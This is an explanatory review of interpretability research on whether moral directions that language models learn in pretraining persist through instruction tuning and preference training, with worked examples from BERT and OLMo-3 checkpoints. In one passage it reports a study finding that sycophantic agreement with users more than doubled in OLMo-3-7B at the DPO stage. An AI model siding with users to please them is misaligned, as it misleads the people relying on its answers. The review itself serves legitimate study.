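# Do Moral Representations Learned in Pretraining Survive Instruction Tuning and RLHF?

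## What a moral direction is, and what it would mean for one to survive training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its developers first train it only to predict the next token in a large amount of text, which nobody has labelled as moral or immoral. Yet the network's internal activity comes to differ consistently between "She robbed her neighbour" and "She phoned her neighbour", and between conduct people approve of and conduct they condemn. Researchers call these patterns moral representations.

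Public chatbots have gone through further training that teaches them to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. This training changes the weights that produce the moral representations. It might leave the representations unchanged, strengthen or weaken them, replace them, or change how much they affect the model's answers. If they survive, much of what an assistant has learned about right and wrong comes from ordinary text, and tools that researchers build on the model before this training may still work afterward. But "survive" can mean several things, and a measurement that shows whether a representation survived in one sense often doesn't show whether it survived in another.

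### How a base model becomes an assistant

A base model has been trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more similar questions, because both patterns appear in documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, divides this training into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to long texts. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant.

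Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate desired outputs on curated examples (*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, 2026). When the examples are instructions with good responses, SFT is also called instruction tuning. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

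Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a second network, called a reward model. People compare responses, and developers train the reward model to predict their choices. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program that tests the answer can do the scoring. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports applying this method after DPO to OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the same institute, using maths problems and prompts with constraints.

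None of these objectives refers to the model's internal vectors. They all act on text, and whatever happens inside is a side effect.

Anyone comparing a base model with its assistant needs to know which of these stages lie between the two. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 recipes as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) goes through SFT, preference optimization and then four rounds of reinforcement learning on text, images and mixed input. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the OLMo 3 Instruct model starts SFT from the SFT version of a separate reasoning model, while another set of OLMo 3 models goes straight from the base to reinforcement learning.

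Some comparisons involve models that share a base but are not successive stages of training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's Instruct version and with an SFT model trained from the same base on the Tülu 3 examples. Meta's Instruct model was not trained from that SFT model.

The training stage matters because a change can arise at a single stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that in OLMo-3-7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user) more than doubled at the DPO stage and remained elevated afterwards. The stage also matters because findings from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 recipes, which have no RLHF stage in the strict sense, apply to RLHF only by analogy.

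### Finding a direction

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer uses these vectors to compute an output, which is added back to them. A token's vector is therefore the sum of its original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

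After the last layer, the model normalizes the final token's vector and scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the result with a fixed vector for that token. The scores therefore depend on the direction of the final token's vector. For example, moving the residual stream along the vector for "Yes" minus the vector for "No" makes "Yes" more likely.

A moral direction is a vector along which moral and neutral inputs, or better and worse ones, separate. The simplest way to get one is to run two sets of texts through the model, record the vectors h at one layer, average each set and subtract:

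v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ is the mean vector of, say, the moral texts, and μ₀ is the mean vector of the neutral ones. The division gives v a length of 1. A new text gets the score s = v · h, which is its position along the direction.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) builds such vectors from the last token of short scenarios. Its categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each vector contrasts one foundation with the others or with breaches of social convention. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) computes one moral-minus-neutral direction from each of three text collections and calls the space these directions span the moral subspace.

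The other usual method is a linear probe, most often a logistic regression:

P(moral | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training finds the weights w and offset b that maximize the probability of the known labels, and the direction is w / ‖w‖. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained five probes of this form, each on scenarios from a different ethical tradition.

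Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions for the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why, using true and false statements. Suppose truth and an unrelated feature lie along directions that are not at right angles. The difference of means still points along the truth direction if the unrelated feature is balanced between the classes. Logistic regression gives a direction tilted away from truth, which avoids interference from the unrelated feature. If both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, with unlimited data the logistic weights point along Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. This direction matches the difference of means when the noise is equal in all directions.

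The tilt does no harm to classification and may help it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four probe types and found logistic regression and a close relative, the linear support vector machine, the most accurate, while the difference of means was reasonably good. The tilt can matter a great deal for intervention, however. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the internal vectors of false statements and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats the false statement like a true one. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions learned from statements about cities, the logistic direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although the two classified about equally well. In the 70B model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

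The logistic direction depends on Σ, so it can rotate when post-training changes some unrelated variation, even if the class means stay the same. A difference of means is therefore safer for comparing checkpoints, the saved copies of a model at different points in training.

Either way, how specifically moral the direction is depends on the contrast used to find it. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) point out that a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral subject, asks for a judgment of conduct, and contains the word "morally". A direction that separates such prompts from neutral ones could depend on any of the three.

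### Kept, rescaled, rotated, newly connected or lost

In the simplest case, post-training leaves a base model's moral direction unchanged: the assistant has the same vector, the two classes are as far apart along it, and it has the same influence on the answer. Post-training may also rescale the direction, so that the classes move apart or together along the same vector, or rotate it, so that the classes separate along a different vector. It may connect the direction to the readout, so that a distinction the base model computed but did not use begins to affect the answer, or it may disconnect a direction that previously had an effect. Or the distinction may disappear, so that no linear probe recovers it.

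Rescaling is a form of reweighting, in which the directions stay the same but their strength or their influence on the answer changes. Loss and complete rotation are forms of rewiring, in which other directions, or other components that compute and read them, replace the old ones. A partial rotation falls between the two. For example, after a rotation of 41 degrees, the new unit vector is about 0.75 times the old one plus 0.66 times a unit vector perpendicular to it. A new connection could be either type of change. It is reweighting if existing components pass on more of the signal, and rewiring if different components now compute or read the direction. Only examining those components can show which it is.

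Researchers use "rewiring" more loosely than this. Yu and colleagues, for example, write that post-training selectively rewires moral geometry, but their main evidence is a change in how far apart moral and conventional texts fall along the foundation vectors, which reweighting alone could produce.

Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. A vector that changes during training might therefore reflect only a change of coordinates. For this reason, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz do not compare directions across checkpoints in *Decoded but Unused* (2026).

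The objection is decisive for two models trained from separate random starts, but much weaker for a base model and a model trained from it. The training settings in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) show that each stage of OLMo 2 starts from the previous stage's weights, so it inherits their coordinates. Du and colleagues also found that truthfulness directions stayed close between Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained versions, while refusal directions did not. A change to the whole coordinate system would ordinarily have moved both.

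### The tests

Researchers train a refit probe afresh on each checkpoint to test whether the information is present. They train a fixed probe on one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to another to test whether the old direction still works. If the old and new directions are unit vectors v_A and v_B, the cosine of the angle between them is cos θ = v_A · v_B, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

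A cosine has to be compared with the value expected by chance, because in thousands of dimensions two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. For OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson put the chance value at 0.012. A stricter comparison, with random directions that follow the spread of the model's real activations, gave an upper end of 0.070. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore a strong resemblance, even though it corresponds to 60 degrees. Noise in the estimates also lowers the cosine, so it helps to know how closely estimates from two halves of the same data agree.

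Separability is the distance between the classes along a direction, measured in units of their spread. Yu and colleagues use a standardized Wasserstein distance. For two distributions of the same shape, this is the gap between their means divided by the pooled standard deviation.

The remaining tests intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, h + αv, and checks whether the output changes. Ablation removes the component along it, h − v(v · h). Patching copies an internal vector, or the output of one component, from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In the simplest cases the five fates would leave these traces:

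| Fate of the direction | Refit probe | Fixed probe | Cosine | Separability | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | same | same | near 1 | same | same effect |
| Rescaled | little change near the ceiling | little change near the ceiling | near 1 | up or down | ablation removes more or less than before |
| Rotated | same | lower | below 1 | same, along the new direction | depends on whether the readout turned too |
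| Newly connected | same | same | near 1 | same | an effect appears |
| Lost | chance | chance | nothing to compare | none | ablation does nothing; steering may still work |

The last entry is possible because later layers may still respond to a direction that earlier layers no longer write to. Similarly, if a direction has rotated but the old vector steers the assistant as well as the new one does, the components that read the old vector have probably not changed.

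### A worked example

Suppose that moral and neutral texts form two clouds of points whose centres are 3 standard deviations apart, with normally distributed noise that is equal in all directions. A difference-of-means probe points along the line between the centres, and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets its threshold midway between them. With that threshold here, each centre is 1.5 standard deviations away from it, so the probe classifies about 93% of texts correctly.

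Now let post-training rotate the concept by an angle θ and change nothing else. Along the old direction the centres are only 3 cos θ apart, so the fixed probe is right with probability

accuracy = Φ(d cos θ / 2)

where d is the separation, here 3, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 41 degrees, roughly the turn that Reblitz-Richardson's cosine of 0.757 implies for the moral subspace of OLMo-3 after SFT, accuracy falls to about 87%. At 90 degrees it is 50%, a coin toss. A refit probe simply finds the new line and stays at 93% throughout.

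| Rotation | Cosine | Fixed probe, classes 3 SD apart | Fixed probe, classes 8 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 41° | 0.75 | 87% | 99.9% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 77% | 98% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 50% | 50% |

The right-hand column shows that on an easy dataset, where the classes lie 8 standard deviations apart, a fixed probe loses little accuracy even when the direction rotates by 60 degrees. Good transfer from base model to assistant therefore does not prove that the direction stayed the same.

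These figures assume that the researcher re-centres the fixed probe, keeping its direction but moving its threshold to the new midpoint between the clouds. Without that step, a shift of all the vectors together can look like damage to the concept. If both clouds in the example move 1.5 standard deviations along the probe's direction without rotating, one centre lands on the old threshold and accuracy drops to 75%. The noise in real activity also varies greatly by direction, so the same cosine can mean a smaller or larger loss than the table shows.

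### Why high accuracy proves so little

A refit probe can combine weak cues from thousands of dimensions. A single cue that sets the classes 1 standard deviation apart gives 69% accuracy. Thirty-six independent cues of that size set them 6 standard deviations apart and give 99.9%. If post-training removed half of those cues, a refit probe would still score 98%. Accuracy has little room to rise once it is near 100%, and moral probes get there early. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that moral probes on OLMo-2 1B reached about 95% accuracy within the first 4,000 steps of pretraining.

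Many of those cues may be single words. The standard pairs in that study differ by one loaded verb, such as "betrayed" versus "greeted", and a classifier given only the words in each sentence, without a language model, reached 86%. Any model that can still process English has to register which word it has just received, so a probe that relies on "betrayed" will succeed at every stage of training, whether or not the model's understanding of betrayal survives.

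Reblitz-Richardson also used a better control, with pairs whose moral difference depends on mild words, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. A probe trained on three sentence patterns and tested on a fourth, with almost no deciding words in common, was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for the word-based classifier. So base models represent more than vocabulary, but a given probe may not rely on that additional information. When Xu and colleagues rephrased their test scenarios without changing the meaning, their probes' predictions for the original and rephrased versions correlated only weakly.

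A model may make little or no use of information that a probe can decode. In the base version of Google's Gemma-3-4B, Konrad and colleagues used a probe to tell sympathetic from condemning accounts of the same act with 92% accuracy, but the difference had no measurable effect on the model's verdict. Liga and colleagues found that the category of a judgment (moral, prudential and so on) was easy to decode, but removing the direction that carries it weakened the preference for the better act by only 2 to 11% in seven of eight models.

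Interventions can also mislead. Xu and colleagues steered along their probe directions and changed whether the model picked option A or option B, but its ethical answers became no more accurate. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark moved the model's judgments of false statements 0.70 of the way to TRUE with a direction learned from probable and improbable text without truth labels, though truth and probability were closely correlated in the statements they tested. Successful steering shows that a push along a direction is enough to change the answer, but not that the model relies on that direction without the push. Ablation, which removes the direction, is better evidence of reliance, but it can miss a direction the model uses if the model can still use a second copy of the information. Almost any large disturbance changes something, so an ablation result means little unless ablating random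 directions of the same size fails to produce it.

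## The moral direction found in BERT

The first moral direction reported in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, came from BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learned to fill in blanked-out words in about 3.3 billion words of English books and Wikipedia. It turns text into vectors that other programs can use, but does not write text itself. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) argued in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* that one line through the space of those vectors runs from things people shouldn't do to things they should, and that BERT picked this up from its training text without any moral instruction.

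### Computing the direction

The method came from work on gender bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues had subtracted the vectors of paired gender words from each other and found one direction that captured most of the variation, as *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) explains. Actions don't come in such pairs, so the moral version starts from a list of single verbs. The 2021 supplement lists 64 of them, though the methods section gives 54. About two dozen are kind or pleasant, such as "smile", "thank" and "comfort", and about two dozen are harmful, such as "murder", "poison" and "slander". The rest are mixed, including "eat", "travel", "lie" and "divorce".

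The researchers put each verb into ten questions, among them "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". They turned each question into one vector and averaged the ten. Every verb went through the same questions, so the differences between the averages come mostly from the verbs. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the line along which the averages xᵢ spread out most:

m = the unit vector that maximizes Σᵢ (m · (xᵢ − x̄))²

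Here x̄ is the mean over all the verbs. A new phrase with vector u gets the score u · m. Dividing every score by the largest absolute score, which belongs to "kill people", gives that phrase a score of −1.

PCA, unlike a difference of means, uses no labels, but the direction it finds depends heavily on which verbs are chosen. If many of the verbs are kind and many others cruel, the difference between the two groups is likely to be the largest source of variation. Schramowski and colleagues checked this by drawing three random sets of 64 verbs from the 1,000 most common in English. Two of the resulting directions correlated moderately with human moral ratings (0.64 and 0.60), and the third did not correlate with them (−0.01). A second list of recognizably good and bad verbs, none of them on the original list, gave nearly the same direction (a correlation of 0.92). The direction is therefore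 stable for lists of recognizably good and bad verbs, but it does not reliably emerge from verbs in general.

The first component accounted for only 25.64% of the variance, though the paper calls this the majority. It was still the only one of the top three components that correlated with human ratings.

The direction may not be specifically moral. The good and bad verbs derive from lists that Jentzsch and colleagues compiled by looking for verbs associated with generally positive and negative words. "Relax" and "celebrate" are pleasant but not morally required. A direction fitted to such a list could represent pleasantness just as easily as morality. The two mostly coincide for short phrases about killing and helping, so those phrases do little to show which one the direction represents.

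### How well it matched people's answers

The human ratings came from two surveys. In the first, 29 participants in Darmstadt answered yes or no to 117 questions such as "Should I steal money?". In the second, 234 online workers from ten countries answered the same questions through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each phrase's human score was the share of yes answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The moral direction's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.78 in the first survey and 0.79 in the second, so a linear fit explains a little over 60% of the variation.

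| Phrase | Score along the direction | Darmstadt | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The direction's score for "killing time" is impressive, because the verb alone would have put the phrase near the bottom. Its score for "eating meat" is badly wrong. On a harder test, with 966 pairs of statements that often differ by only a few words, the direction identified the more acceptable statement 84% of the time.

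The paper also used the score to filter the output of GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI. At each step, the filter removed candidate words that would have lowered the text's score below a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the share of toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%. So the score is useful for spotting offensive text. The experiment can't show whether BERT itself relies on the direction, since BERT was only scoring another model's output.

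### The encoder had already been fine-tuned

The paper's vectors came from Sentence-BERT (SBERT), not raw BERT. Other researchers had made SBERT by training BERT further so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The paper still calls the moral direction BERT's throughout, and later authors accepted this description. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, summarize the finding as human-like moral judgment "even without fine-tuning".

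One passage in the paper says that the experiments use SBERT, a fine-tuned version of BERT, but another mentions only SBERT's "pooling mechanism", which could mean just averaging raw BERT's word vectors. The supplement makes SBERT far more likely. It lists the encoder's average score on a set of sentence-similarity tests as 76.55, the same figure that *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reports for its fine-tuned large model. Averaged raw BERT vectors score 54.81, below the 61.32 of GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. Ramezani and Xu, who followed the same procedure, name their encoder as bert-large-nli-mean-tokens, which is the fine-tuned model.

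The "nli" in that name stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Reimers and Gurevych fine-tuned BERT on about a million such labelled sentence pairs. The network turns the two sentences into vectors u and v, and a classifier predicts the label from u, v and the absolute difference |u − v|. One pass through the data was enough and took less than 20 minutes.

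None of those labels marks anything as right or wrong, so nobody trained the encoder to make moral judgments. But the experiment alone cannot show that the direction comes from pretraining, because the encoder was also trained on about a million human-labelled examples before the direction was measured.

### Five languages, with and without the tuning

A follow-up from an overlapping group supplied the missing comparison, though its main question was whether models absorb different moral norms from different languages. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, translated the verbs and questions into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They took one single-language model for each of the five languages, along with XLM-R, which Facebook had trained on text in about a hundred. First they averaged each model's raw token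 vectors. Then they fine-tuned the models on inference data in the matching language, or in all five for XLM-R, and fitted the direction again. They also tried a multilingual BERT in its raw form only. The figures are correlations with the ratings of the online workers:

| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language models, raw | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
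| Single-language models, tuned | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| XLM-R, raw | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| XLM-R, tuned | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Multilingual BERT, raw | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |

A principal component has no natural sign, so −0.13 is as weak as 0.13 and no worse. The raw English model therefore shows next to nothing, and the same model after about half an hour of tuning agrees with people better than the original paper's encoder did. (This was the smaller BERT-base, so it isn't an exact before-and-after of the 2021 experiment.)

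The models made some crude mistakes despite high correlations. When Hämmerl and colleagues scored film subtitles, the tuned models often seemed to react to single words. In English, "Traitors like you!" got positive scores of 0.19 from the English model and 0.72 from XLM-R, presumably because of "like you". XLM-R gave the German "Pures Gift" (pure poison) 0.65, probably because it confused "Gift" with the English "gift", and gave "Ich erwürg dich!" (I'll strangle you!) 0.90 for no obvious reason. The models handled negation so badly that the researchers removed "not" and "never" from a moral questionnaire before scoring it. Even then, scores for "It is better to do good than to do bad" ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive.

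The models differed between languages, but not in the way that people do. On the questionnaire, no model's pattern of answers matched that of the average respondents from any country the researchers compared. The correlations in the table can't show whether the models reflect differences between speakers of different languages, because they compare every language with the same survey, which did not specifically recruit Arabic or Czech speakers.

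### Did the tuning uncover the direction or supply it?

The jump from −0.13 to 0.86 may not reflect new knowledge, because PCA can produce such a jump when very little has changed. Suppose the raw vectors vary by 4 units along some unrelated feature, such as how common a verb is, and by 3 units along a moral line. PCA returns the unrelated feature because it varies more, and the correlation with human ratings is near zero. If tuning shrinks the unrelated variation to 2 units, PCA returns the moral line and the correlation rises sharply, even though the vectors' positions along that line are the same. A linear probe could have found the moral line both before and after tuning.

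Some evidence supports this reading. Without any sentence tuning, the Chinese model reached 0.70, and multilingual BERT reached 0.65 in English and 0.62 in Chinese. BERT's word predictions also carry some moral content. Schramowski and colleagues had BERT fill in the blank in "Killing people is a … behaviour", and it ranked "criminal" first, with "dangerous" and "bad" among its top five. However, its predictions for "Helping old people" also included "dangerous".

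GPT-2 is a cleaner case because it was trained only to predict the next word. For each action, Ramezani and Xu calculated the log ratio of the probabilities GPT-2 gave to opposite endings such as "right" and "wrong", then averaged over five pairs of endings. The resulting scores correlated at 0.80 with the online workers' ratings, as high as the fine-tuned BERT encoder's. Pretraining can evidently supply this much moral knowledge, or at least the English-speaking version of it. A larger GPT-2 reached only 0.21 when tested against country-level moral opinion across 55 countries. These tests measured only the model's outputs, so they don't show that the knowledge lies along a single direction inside it.

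The moral direction may come from the tuning data. Word vectors learned from context tend to put opposites close together, because words like "love" and "hate" occur in similar sentences. Inference training rewards the network for telling contradictory sentences apart, and a sentence about comforting a child contradicts one about attacking the same child. A million such examples might well stretch an axis from kind to cruel, or even create one, without any moral labels.

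Tuning can change what the direction measures. In an earlier short paper, *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) used a version of XLM-R tuned partly on translated sentence pairs, and warned that its moral scores might agree across languages because of that training. The training had in fact nearly erased the differences between languages. In the later paper, moral scores from that version correlated between languages at 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.78 to 0.95 in the version tuned without explicitly matching translations.

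Inference data don't seem to be enough on their own to produce a clear moral direction, though. Reimers and Gurevych report that Google's Universal Sentence Encoder was also trained partly on such data, yet Schramowski and colleagues found no single clear moral direction in it. The two encoders differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. A proper test would run the same inference training on a network with random weights, and train a supervised moral probe on raw BERT. None of these papers did either, and none measured the cosine similarity between the raw and tuned directions.

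Pretraining probably supplied most of the distinction between good and bad, and the tuning made it prominent enough for PCA to find. In the terms used earlier, that would be rescaling. But the evidence doesn't rule out that the tuning built part of the direction.

Tuning without moral labels doesn't always make moral distinctions visible. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) tuned a sentence encoder on unlabelled tweets by pulling each tweet's vector towards a slightly altered copy of itself and away from the vectors of other tweets. A two-dimensional map of the results showed no clusters for the separate moral foundations, but clear clusters appeared when they used human labels in the tuning. The unlabelled version may still have contained the information, because a two-dimensional map can hide structure that a probe would find.

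### What researchers use instead

Research on moral differences between cultures has largely moved from studying models' vectors to evaluating their answers. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) describes a shift towards evaluating the moral reasoning of multilingual models, and *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' judgments with international surveys. These tests measure a model's answers about topics such as divorce or euthanasia in different settings, but they can't show whether an internal representation has survived further training.

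To study that question, researchers now take vectors directly from the residual stream of a text-generating model and use labelled contrasts instead of PCA, as Yu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson do. Without a separate sentence encoder, a direction found in a base model cannot be a result of later tuning.

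## OLMo-3 followed from pretraining through reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints of OLMo-3 from every stage of training, so researchers can measure a moral direction in the base model and again after each later stage. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson did this for the 7-billion-parameter version at 25 points in pretraining and post-training. The moral subspace turned by about 41 degrees during SFT and barely moved afterwards. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training reorients the model's moral comprehension without teaching it again. The measurements support part of that conclusion, but they don't show whether SFT had any effect specific to moral representations.

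### Building the moral subspace

The subspace comes from three collections of text. Moral Stories contrasts concrete actions, Understanding Fables contains short narratives with a moral lesson, and the commonsense part of ETHICS consists of everyday statements. Each moral text has a neutral counterpart. In one illustrative pair, a shopper returns extra change that the cashier gave her by mistake, while in the neutral version she counts her change before leaving.

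Reblitz-Richardson averaged the residual-stream vectors of each text's tokens at layer 16 of 32. The three moral-minus-neutral directions, one for each collection, span three of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

Simpler constructions worked badly. Moral Stories alone yielded a single dominant direction, which accounted for 7.5% of the variance in the differences between its pairs. Covering 90% of the variance in the pooled differences took a subspace of 385 dimensions, and even random directions had 0.7 to 0.8 of their length inside it, so almost any direction would have looked moral by that measure.

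The directions mark moral content, whether the conduct described is good or bad. The honest shopper and a greedy fable dog that loses its bone by snapping at its reflection both fall on the moral side. The subspace can therefore show whether the model still represents a text as being about right and wrong, but not whether it still ranks better conduct above worse.

The moral direction's accuracy as a classifier also varies between datasets. In a check for memorized text, it classified 97% of the fables correctly, but only 70% of the held-out ETHICS items and 67% of the Moral Stories items. Paraphrasing the texts didn't lower any of these scores, so the direction doesn't depend on their exact wording.

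### What stayed and what moved

At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson computed the directions again and compared them with those of the fully pretrained model:

| Checkpoint | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 of pretraining | 0.869 | 30° |
| End of pretraining | 0.999 | under 3° |
| After SFT | 0.757 | 41° |
| After preference optimization | 0.757 | 41° |
| During reinforcement learning | 0.757 to 0.759 | 41° |

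At step 1,000, the moral direction was already within 30 degrees of its final position. That is only about 0.1% of the way through pretraining, since Maruyama and Pace's *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* used first-stage checkpoints of the same model as late as step 900,000. A model that early has learned little beyond which words tend to occur together, so much of the direction probably reflects vocabulary.

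In net terms, SFT rotated the direction more than all the pretraining after step 1,000, so the paper's phrase "survives alignment" sounds a little too strong. The paper also compares the 0.999 with the refusal direction's cosine of 0.155, but the 0.155 is measured between the base and Instruct models. The comparable figure for the moral subspace is 0.757, which is still far higher than 0.155.

Two directions can have a high cosine just because a few coordinates dominate the residual stream, since every direction then points partly along them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that a single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest in OLMo-3 accounted for 1.4%, so this doesn't explain the cosine of 0.757.

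Two other measurements stayed constant, but neither is as informative as it sounds. A refit probe was 100% accurate at every checkpoint, and the effective dimension of the representation it reads was always five.

Perfect accuracy may show only that the model still distinguishes words. Maruyama and Pace found that their harmfulness directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly even near the random start of training. When they rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, the score for some early directions dropped from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. On a harder test, with harmful and harmless prompts matched in structure, the untrained network was close to chance. Reblitz-Richardson's probes also transferred almost perfectly from one text collection to another at every checkpoint, which is better evidence that they detected something general,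 though collections of moral texts can share vocabulary.

The count may have stayed at five because of the method. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on base models, one for each moral foundation, and counted the principal components needed to cover 90% of the variance among their directions. Six vectors span at most five dimensions after their mean is subtracted, so five was the highest possible count. Six unrelated random directions would also score five, because their five components would be about equal and four would cover only about 80% of the variance. If the OLMo-3 measurement uses the same method, as its wording suggests, a constant five shows only that the foundations had not merged into a few directions.

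### How single and how rigid the rotation was

Reblitz-Richardson describes the change as "a single rigid rotation", where "single" means that the subspace turned during SFT and then stopped. The evidence that it stopped is indirect, because every cosine in the table compares a checkpoint with the base model. A direction could keep moving while staying 41 degrees from where it started, just as the tip of a clock hand moves while staying the same distance from the centre.

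A large hidden movement is unlikely, though. If a later stage turned the direction by a further angle φ, in a way unrelated to the original direction, the cosine with the base model would become

cos(base, new) = 0.757 × cos φ

A further turn of 10 degrees would lower the cosine with the base direction to about 0.745, and a turn of 20 degrees would lower it to 0.711. A turn of more than about 3 degrees during preference optimization would have been visible even after rounding, unless part of it happened to lead back towards the base direction.

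The Instruct model's SFT starts from the SFT version of the reasoning model, a warm start that improved benchmark scores according to *Olmo 3*. The comparison between the base and SFT models therefore covers two rounds of training on different data, and either or both may have caused the 41-degree turn.

"Rigid" means that the three source directions kept the same angles to one another while they turned. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of each direction's length lies in the plane spanned by the other two:

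| Source | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | 0.537 | 0.523 |
| Understanding Fables | 0.664 | 0.637 |
| ETHICS | 0.569 | 0.555 |

These small differences are the paper's best evidence for a rigid rotation. However, they involve only three directions and provide no evidence about the other 4,093 dimensions.

The paper also gives only one cosine per checkpoint, which it attributes in some places to a direction and in others to the subspace. A full comparison of two three-dimensional subspaces requires three angles. If U and W are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of UᵀW. A single figure can hide differences between the angles. For example, cosines of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.57 also average 0.757.

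Even a perfectly rigid rotation can give the new direction information that the old one lacked. The component perpendicular to the old direction could carry moral information that the base model stored elsewhere, or features from assistant training that happen to differ between moral and neutral texts.

### Did the whole space turn?

Treating the cosine of 0.757 as evidence about morality assumes that SFT did not merely rotate the coordinates of the whole residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning starts with the base model's coordinates, and there is reason to expect training to keep them. Such a rotation would not change the training loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Some drift is still possible because common optimizers rescale each weight's step separately.

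OLMo-3's representations also can't be rotated as freely as those in the idealized models where the objection holds exactly. OLMo-3 normalizes each layer's output and multiplies each coordinate by a separate learned factor before adding the result to the residual stream. An arbitrary rotation would not preserve that operation.

The strongest evidence that the coordinates did not drift during training is that the direction was nearly stationary late in pretraining and again after SFT. If they had drifted, the cosines would have declined steadily over hundreds of thousands of pretraining steps and throughout reinforcement learning.

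This makes a meaningless change of coordinates unlikely, but SFT may still have changed how the model represents all text. A base model processes a sentence as part of a document, while an assistant is trained to treat it as a user's message to respond to. If directions for past tense, sport and cooking also turned by 41 degrees, the turn would not be specific to morality, but if they turned by only 10 degrees, SFT would have changed moral representations more than others.

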